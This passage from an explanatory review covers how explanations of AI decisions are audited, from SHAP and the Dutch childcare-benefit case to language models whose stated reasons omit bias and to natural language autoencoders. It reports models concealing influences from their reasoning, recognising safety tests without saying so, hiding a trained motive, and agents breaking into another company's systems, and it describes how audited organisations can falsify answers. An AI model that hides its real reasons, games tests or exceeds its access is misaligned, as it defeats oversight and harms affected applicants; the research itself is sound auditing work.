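It is also doubtful that the charts worked. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and the difference that luck produces between two averages tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, as these participants were, would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points through luck alone. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter, but their results are very close to what luck would produce.

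Explanations may be better at exposing individual biased predictions than at comparing models. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate-speech detection, found that attributions could flag biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest model, according to a summary in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026).

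### Debiasing a legal classifier

If fairer models also had more faithful explanations, auditors could use one as a sign of the other. El Kacemi and colleagues tested whether they do on 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a language model to predict which articles of the human rights convention each applicant said a state had violated. To try to weaken stereotypes, they trained a second version with a penalty that pushed apart the model's internal representations of opposite words about warmth and competence. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

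| Average over five runs | Original | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency of SHAP explanations (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The penalty did not make the predictions fairer, and accuracy hardly changed. But the explanations got worse in all five runs on sufficiency, measured with the top 5% of words, while comprehensiveness stayed about the same. When El Kacemi and colleagues paired the words at random, the explanations got worse by a similar amount, so the cause was this kind of penalty, not its content about stereotypes.

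An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have seen them change and might have assumed that the model's fairness had changed too. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be measured directly. Because debiasing failed, the study can't show what happens to explanations when it succeeds. The researchers also grouped documents crudely, by keyword, and put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in the same gender group. Measuring sufficiency requires hiding most of a document, so the penalty may have changed how the model reacts to hidden words rather than how well SHAP describes its normal behaviour.

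### The Dutch childcare-benefit system

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the best-known public case, in which a model used nationality directly. From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to give each childcare-benefit claim a risk score, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

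The office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had made only small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, but had to repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The model was only one cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and they interpreted the repayment rules very strictly. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

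Parents, their lawyers and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws did much to expose the affair. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families. The Dutch Data Protection Authority then investigated, and reported in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality in its risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, and had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

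The authority established the role of nationality by investigating the office and its systems. No explanation of a risk score revealed any of this. According to Amnesty, the officials who reviewed a high-scoring claim received no information about why the model had selected it, so they could not tell the parents why. Some parents who asked for their files got pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

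Correct explanations might have exposed part of the problem earlier. If nationality raised an applicant's score, a complete explanation would have included it, though a list of the top three reasons might have omitted it. Anyone with access to the model could also have changed the nationality field and compared the scores. But explanations of the model would not have revealed the searches for organised fraud, because officials themselves chose which nationalities to search for.

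The office stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. After that, a correct explanation of a score could not include nationality as a factor, even if other inputs still led officials to check a disproportionate number of claims from parents without Dutch nationality.

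## When the organisation under review supplies the explanation

The Dutch data protection authority could conduct its own investigation of the benefits office, but a rejected loan applicant usually has only the lender's explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A developer debugging her own model gains nothing from a misleading explanation, but a lender that expects a discrimination complaint benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to contest.

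### One refusal, several defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for a decision. Each explanation method reports a different property of the model, and people can reasonably want to know any of these properties. Tests can exclude methods that ignore the model altogether, but they cannot show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. The supplier therefore gets to choose. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the lender could choose from at least these options:

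| Choice | Option that hides the postcode | Option that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Counterfactual: "with low debt, you would have got the loan" | Sufficient reason: "high debt and a flagged postcode" |
| Reference input for Shapley values | Applicant with only a flagged postcode: income 1, debt 6, postcode 0 | Applicant with only high debt: income 1, debt 0, postcode 4 |
| Grouping of features | Income 1, "credit risk" (debt and postcode together) 6 | Income 1, debt 4, postcode 2 |
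| Number of reasons | One: "high debt" | Two: "high debt" and "flagged postcode" |

Every entry is true of the loan model. The lender could choose the left-hand options without intending to hide anything. A compliance officer might prefer them because they are shorter.

Real models leave more room for choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A lender that picks one of two equally accurate models also picks the explanations its customers will get. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

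Bordt and colleagues are right that requiring an explanation to be correct leaves the supplier a lot of freedom. But they go too far when they conclude that there is no notion of a correct explanation. "Short employment history" is a false explanation of the loan model whatever the lender chooses, and anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual.

### What the applicant can check

The applicant can check that the explanation fits her own case, since she has high debt and the lender refused her. But she would have to see other people's cases to know whether high debt always leads to refusal.

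Le Merrer and Trédan prove in *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) that a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out discrimination, even if the service must always give one that fits the person and the decision. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. Campaigners traditionally expose such a bouncer by sending several people who differ only in skin colour.

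Applicants could also compare their explanations. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants claims that it refuses everyone with high debt. The 50 approved applicants with high debt contradict this, so a refused applicant who talks to one random applicant has about a 5% chance of finding a contradiction. If she talks to twenty, the chance is about 64%. Contradictions are harder to find when a model has many features. Le Merrer and Trédan simulated such comparisons with a neural network and the German credit data, and found that the chance of exposing a false explanation was low in practical settings. If the lender had given the counterfactual about debt instead, comparisons would never contradict it, because it is true.

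Auditors who run explanation tools themselves can also be misled. Popoola and Sheppard report that researchers have made discriminatory models appear harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations.

### The AXE test

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE that is meant to catch misleading attributions. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output for real people. It works like this:

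1. Take one person's explanation and keep the n features with the largest attributions, whatever their sign.
2. In a file of real people and the model's outputs for them, ignore all other features.
3. Find the k people who are most similar to this person on the remaining features.
4. Predict the model's output for this person from its outputs for those k people.
5. Repeat this for everyone in the file. The score is the share of correct predictions.

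Suppose a lender refuses all women and approves all men, and debt is unrelated to sex. If the explanation for a woman's refusal names sex, her nearest neighbours are other women. The lender refused all of them, so predicting her outcome from theirs gives the right answer. If the explanation names debt, her nearest neighbours are men and women with similar debts. About half of them got loans, so the prediction is little better than a guess.

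Many tests of explanations, including deletion tests, query the model on altered inputs, as LIME and SHAP do. The choice of alterations can favour a particular method, as with explanation infidelity, and Rawal and colleagues found that a model modified to mislead LIME or SHAP can also mislead such a test. AXE therefore uses only real people, so its results don't depend on how the model behaves on people who don't exist.

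The researchers tried AXE on ten models that decided by sex or race alone but had been altered to mislead LIME or SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents the results again as evidence that AXE can detect when a model uses a protected feature. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) The table shows the range of AXE scores for explanations that named different features as most important.

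| Data | Protected feature | Innocuous feature meant to mislead | Any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 |
| Communities and crime | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

AXE scored the true explanation highest for all ten models. Of two tests that use altered inputs, the prediction gap on important features failed for three models, and the prediction gap on unimportant features failed for seven.

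These models were easy cases because each used a single feature that could predict nearly all of its outputs. Rawal and colleagues also wrote the competing explanations by hand, naming one feature in each. The loan model is a harder case. If every explanation names only debt, and each applicant's neighbours are all the people with the same debt level, AXE predicts 950 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, a score of 0.95. Naming postcode as well raises the score to 1. An auditor could easily overlook such a small difference, even though the debt-only explanations leave out postcode.

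The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. If a model approves seven people in ten, a useless feature can score about 0.7, because a test that mostly predicts approval will be right about that often. The auditor has to compare the lender's explanation with one that names the protected feature, which is possible only if the file contains that feature.

A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the feature either. Like conditional Shapley values, AXE can credit a feature that the model never receives. If ethnicity and postcode always coincide, explanations that name either one get the same perfect score, even if the model uses only postcode.

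### What each level of access allows

What an auditor can verify depends largely on what the organisation hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates by group | Whether outcomes differ between groups | Which feature causes the difference |
| Past records with decisions | The same, plus whether a stated rule had exceptions and how an explanation scores on AXE | How the model treats combinations that nobody has submitted |
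| Queries of the auditor's choice | Whether a counterfactual is true, and whether editing religion changes a decision | How the model reaches its outputs, and whether customers face the same model |
| The model, its code and its training data | Sufficient reasons, internal labels, and explanations with the auditor's own settings | Whether the organisation uses these files, and why it preferred this model to another |

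Auditors often don't get even the second level. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe that organisations mostly grant access on their own terms rather than according to what the research needs. They think better access could have avoided much of the dispute over ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. AI companies are no more open. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

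Poor data can make even a simple audit unreliable. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, in which the auditor only had to compare outcomes between groups. Sharing less data or anonymising individual records, both common ways to protect privacy, could greatly increase the auditor's errors. In the loan example, the lender refuses 20% of minority applicants and 10% of the majority. With 500 records from each group, the margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 4 percentage points. With 50 from each, it is about 14, so the auditor could not rule out equal refusal rates.

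For this kind of audit, more queries help more than access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate the gaps from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest of these networks. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifiers' outputs.

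Bordt and colleagues advise that an auditor with query access to the model should ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, since a lender has no interest in giving explanations that reveal it. But an auditor may also need to know whether customers received true reasons, and to find out she has to compare the explanations with the results of her own queries.

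### When the answers may be false

An auditor can check the lender's model by querying it only if the answers come from that model. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers to test how well an auditor could detect falsified answers. They measured success as the chance that a falsified answer looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only yes/no predictions, this chance stayed at about 0.5 however many queries she made. It rose to about 0.58 on average when she also saw the score behind each prediction, and to about 0.69 when she saw all the internal layers.

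The classifiers had only five input features, and the auditor's detector was trained on about a thousand other classifiers whose answers were already labelled honest or false. A real auditor would not have such training data. However, a real auditor could compare the lender's answers with decision letters that applicants have already received, while the detector classified each answer separately.

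In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study what such independent evidence can achieve. Their auditor has a set of cases with known correct outcomes and becomes suspicious if the organisation's answers disagree with too many of them. They prove that this cannot work if the organisation knows what the auditor expects, for instance because the cases come from a public dataset. The organisation can then give answers that look both fair and honest. Auditors should therefore keep their test cases private.

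Even private cases may not be enough. To hide the gap of 10 percentage points in the loan example, the lender would have to falsify only 50 answers out of 1,000. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, even the answers of models that had not been manipulated differed from the auditor's labels on roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so an extra 5% would hardly stand out. Organisations could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points in these experiments, which used employment records and photographs of celebrities. Even with 5,000 test cases, they could still hide some gap on every task except recognising whether a person was smiling, on which unmanipulated models make few mistakes. Credit decisions are probably closer to the harder tasks, because nobody can predict repayment very accurately.

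These results assume that the organisation recognises the auditor's queries and sees them all before answering. Applications sent one at a time through the lender's ordinary website would be harder to recognise as the auditor's. The organisation can also change its model after the audit, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend continuous auditing.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude more broadly that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a decision process is fair. They are right about the process, since different processes can produce identical answers. But an auditor who gets honest answers can still verify how a model behaves, which is enough to settle many complaints.

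Cryptography can provide some of the missing trust without making the model public. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the lender publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that binds the lender to one set of model parameters and explanation settings. With each explanation, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the lender used the sealed model and followed the agreed method, without seeing the parameters. The lender can then no longer change the method or settings from one complaint to the next.

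The proof guarantees only that the lender calculated the explanation as agreed. The protocol uses LIME, and a LIME explanation can misdescribe the model even when it is calculated correctly.

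## Language models that state their own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to assess loan applications can give it each application as text and ask for a decision with reasons. If the model refuses a loan, it will write something like "the applicant's debts are too large for her income". This reads like an explanation from a human official, and the lender gets it without having to use LIME, choose a reference input or interpret a number.

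LIME and SHAP measure a model's behavior by running it on altered inputs, and they calculate their explanations from its outputs. A language model's stated reasons involve no such measurement. The model generates them like all its text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on huge amounts of human writing, from which it learns what reasons for a refusal usually sound like. They then reward it for answers that are correct or that people rate highly. Neither kind of training compares the stated reasons with the computation behind the decision, so the reasons tend to be plausible whether or not they are true.

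The reasons a language model states can affect its decision. When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, that text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, and the model may need it on hard problems. But Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that reasoning can be necessary for reaching an answer without containing all the information the model used.

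Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) lists several later tests of stated reasons. In one of them, Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning text and checked whether the answer changed.

A model's explanation can be true even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, so researchers need one kind of test for omitted influences and another for the stated reasons.

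### Finding influences that the text leaves out

Arcuschin and colleagues look for what they call unverbalised biases, factors that systematically change a model's decisions but that its reasoning does not cite as a justification. Their method needs only the ability to query the model:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts, take three from each group, and ask another language model which factors in them might affect a decision. It sees the applications but not the tested model's answers.
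2. For each candidate factor, write two versions of every application, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or reverses it, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Run the tested model on both versions and find the pairs in which its decisions differ.
4. Test whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
5. Check whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs cites the factor as a justification, and discard the factor if it does so in more than 30% of cases.

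For the fourth step, they use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with two identical decisions. Let b be the number of applications that the model approves only in the version with the factor, and c the number it approves only in the version without it. If the factor has no systematic influence, b and c should be about equal. The usual form of the test calculates:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is the difference between the two approval rates, (b − c)/n, where n is the number of applications. Testing many factors makes a false alarm more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors they test. With fifty factors, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.001.

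They also save queries by discarding factors early. Before any test, they drop factors that the model already cites in more than 30% of its answers to the unaltered applications. They then start with 200 applications, double the sample at each stage, and stop testing a factor when the evidence for it is very strong or when it has almost no chance of becoming significant. This saves about a third of the queries.

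The comparison is valid only if the two versions differ in the tested factor alone. A second language model checked for unintended differences and removed 42% of the candidate factors, but some flawed pairs may remain. The method also finds only factors that a person or model thought to test.

### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 2,500 synthetic loan applications to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Two versions of one application had identical financial details and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version, describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a factor in either explanation.

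Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion, or about 92 more approvals. The p-value was 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. These two figures and the formula for z imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of the flips may be random, since a language model can give different answers to similar or identical texts. Random flips should go both ways equally often, so the imbalance is the evidence that religion mattered.

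The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A real auditor would find religion's influence harder to detect than someone reading those responses, because each applicant submits only one version of the application and nothing marks the cases where religion changed the decision.

The debt ratio, the reason stated in the refusal, could be correct as a counterfactual, since the applicant might well have got the loan with less debt. But the ratio was not enough for a refusal, because the model approved an application with exactly the same ratio. An applicant who received only the refusal could not discover this, since she does have the debt it mentions.

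Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor's influence on decisions a "bias" whether or not the influence is wrong. They treat each finding as something for an auditor to examine. Religion is an obviously suspect factor in lending, but an employer might have a good reason to consider a candidate's language skills, even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention them.

### Seven models and three tasks

The researchers tested Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 on loan approval, hiring and university admissions. The table lists the factors that changed the models' decisions but were not regularly mentioned in their reasoning.

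| Task (number of applications) | What the models favoured | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336) | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish skills | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500) | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
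| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions (1,500) | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

These shifts are small, and a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured the minority group, which would be very unlikely if the effects were noise.

To check that the method can find a hidden influence, the researchers instructed one of the Gemma models to favour or disfavour particular factors. In half of the 80 trials they told it to keep this out of its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden influences and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checked the reasoning mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the factor.

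A factor may still have influenced a model that is missing from the table. Demographic factors appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's answers than in the other models' answers. One race-related factor came up in 67.5% of its answers to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok's answers sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, and Arcuschin and colleagues say that its biases still exist but are not hidden.

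In loan decisions, however, Grok's explanation dismissed heritage as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The definition counts even this dismissal as a mention. If heritage did change the decision, the dismissal would be false, which is worse than leaving heritage out, yet the method would exclude the case because it treats the influence as openly stated. A lender could therefore pass this test with a model whose explanations deny every influence on its decisions.

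Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which has had such training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that has not. On the loan task, the two had the same number of unverbalised biases, though not the same ones.

### Hiring and the direction of the biases

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found by hand that race and gender affected models' hiring decisions without the models saying so. They gave models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In earlier, simpler tests, such instructions had largely removed the bias. The bias came back when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.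 Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks found that cues to race still shifted models' decisions when CVs had no names. The cue was membership of an alumni group, either at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Under the method of Arcuschin and colleagues, reasoning that cited the alumni group would not count as mentioning race, because the group is a proxy.

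A larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), found effects in a similar direction, except for disability. It tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after this training and found that it greatly increased all three effects. In earlier experiments, by contrast, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones.

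The direction of the bias can also reverse. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 4,100 CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names, but they listed languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of different groups. The 18 models tested tended to favour CVs that suggested the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. So an auditor can't assume either that a model favours minorities or that it disfavours them.

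Tan and colleagues also ran every test with and without a request for a short rationale before the decision. Asking for reasons did not consistently make the decisions fairer, and for some models it increased the differences between groups. By contrast, Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects in their hiring task than Karvonen and Marks did, and suggest that this may be because the models reasoned first. A lender therefore can't treat a request for reasons as a safeguard against discrimination.

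### Biased answers without biased reasoning

Looking for stereotypes in a model's stated reasoning might reveal biased decisions, even when the reasoning doesn't name the deciding factor. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models and 58,492 questions about eleven kinds of social bias. In some questions, the model must say which of two people committed a crime when the text gives no evidence against either. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype.

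The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. Even at 0.6, one would account for only 36% of the variation in the other, so screening the reasoning for stereotypes would miss many biased answers.

The link may be somewhat stronger than this suggests, because another language model decided which reasoning counted as biased, and its mistakes would tend to lower the correlation. Rajwal and colleagues also found that inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt made all five models' answers less biased. The text therefore influences the answer, although it is an unreliable guide to what else influenced it. The researchers contrast the models with people, assuming that people's biased decisions go with biased thoughts, but they did not test any people.

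### Supplying the fact that the model called missing

When a model gives a specific reason for a decision, a tester can change the input to address that reason and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a lending model refuses an application and explains that it "does not state how long the applicant has been employed". If this is the reason, adding the information should make approval more likely. An applicant who relies on the explanation would make the same change, and would bear the consequences if the explanation were wrong.

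Rastogi ran a version of this test on questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. A small Llama model chose one film, and its stated reason for ruling out another was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence did not need to be true, because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence.

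Any added text might change the answer, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football. The model kept its original choice. He then added each sentence separately to the profile of a film that the model had not mentioned, and it kept its choice again.

This example worked, but the overall results were mixed. The table shows whether the supposedly missing fact changed the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did.

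| Profile that Rastogi edited | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model had rejected | yes | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| An option it had not mentioned | no clear effect | no clear effect | yes, but only because of one model |

In the top left cell, among cases where only one of the two sentences switched the model to the edited option, the relevant sentence did so 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). This is some evidence that the stated reasons sometimes matter. The evidence is weaker because the result did not repeat with three other models, though that test may have been too small to detect the effect.

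Rastogi's clearest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to one of six options. The sentence changed the model's choice more often when he added it to the rejected option than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Without this control, a tester who supplied missing facts could easily mistake the effect of editing a profile for proof that the model's reason was true.

In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact, so the stated reason was false. A lender could catch such errors automatically by checking each stated reason against the application, without access to the model's internals.

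Rastogi's models have only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested date from 2025. Evidence on current models is about how much they can work out without writing it down. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding is about discrimination, but both suggest that newer models may leave more out of their written reasoning.

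### Bias inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for influences there. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are intermediate results of the model's computation. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations for texts about men, doing the same for texts about women, and subtracting one average from the other.

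Karvonen and Marks used such directions to test what caused the bias in hiring. They found the directions for race and gender in one set of invented scenarios, then ran the hiring task again while holding the activations at the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. Race was probably at least part of the reason for the gap between the alumni groups, since removing the race direction reduced it, though a model might also have responded to a university's prestige. This is much better evidence than the models' own reasoning, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the decisions changed.

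A model can also have an internal bias that doesn't show in its outputs. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller calculated a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then asked three small open models questions about various occupations, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activations lay in the direction of expertise:

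expertise score = h · e / ‖e‖

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and e is the expertise direction. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, assuming that a model writes more complex text for an expert.

Fuentes and Mueller report that race, gender and income affected the expertise score, while the reading level varied mainly with income. If so, a test of the answers alone would have missed the effects of race and gender. But their evidence for those two effects is not entirely clear, because they write in one caption that they saw no significant differences by race or gender.

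They also showed that the expertise direction can affect decisions. Adding it to the smallest model's activations during a hiring task raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. A large enough difference in the expertise score could therefore change a decision, but this experiment doesn't show that the differences between demographic groups are that large.

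For an auditor, "the model represents women as less expert" and "the model refused her because she is a woman" are separate claims, and the first can be correct when the second is false. The internal difference may still deserve attention, since a change in the prompt or the task could cause it to affect outcomes.

### Translating activations into text

Looking for a direction works only if the researcher already suspects a particular concept. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to turn activations into readable text without such a guess. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation.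 Training rewards the pair for making the difference between the two activations small:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, both scaled to length 1.

The descriptions can reveal things that a model's own text leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test that checks whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In 16% of cases, the descriptions suggested that Claude had recognised that it was being tested, although it never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one.

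*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that the verbaliser does more than guess what text the model was reading and paraphrase it. The experiment used three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. When all three read the same text, the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, so it must have drawn on the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that NLAs recovered the secret word for most such models. NLAs did worse than the best existing methods at a different task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned through further training.

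Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this is a fundamental problem. A description earns a high reward if it contains enough information to identify the activation, even if it wrongly explains what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "short employment history" whenever a lending model's activation encoded a flagged postcode. The reconstructor could learn to reconstruct the right activation from this phrase, and the pair would get a perfect score even though the description would mislead everyone who read it. Šekrst and Geld think people make the same mistake with chains of thought when they take text that accompanies a process for a report on that process.

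Experiments show that the concern is justified. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had another language model check each claim against the text the original model had been reading. They also gave a language model only the description and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

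| Model that the NLA describes | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Most of the claims had no support, but the descriptions were still extremely useful for prediction. For example, one source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several made-up names instead, but it was right that the passage had just stated somebody's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. A modified training method reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

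The test compares the descriptions with the source text, not with the model's computation. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be a true report of something the model inferred, such as an applicant's religion from her name. It is hard to explain invented names this way. A supported claim may also be irrelevant, since a description could correctly mention an applicant's debt even if the debt had no effect on the decision.

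Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to detect than invented details about the text. Its researchers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of computation, since they write hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation, and using one requires access to the activations.

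Reading for themes suits a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test. It is less suitable for investigating an accusation of discrimination, where it matters whether the model responded to an applicant's religion, ethnicity or immigration status. But an NLA could help fill the main gap in the method of Arcuschin and colleagues by suggesting factors that nobody had thought to test. If its descriptions of a lending model keep mentioning religion, an auditor can edit the sentence about religion in many applications and count how many decisions change.

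## What the law requires of stated reasons

A lender whose language model writes "the applicant's debts are too large for her income" may want to copy that sentence into its refusal letter. In the US, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must give the person an adverse action notice, which has to state the principal reasons or her right to ask for them.

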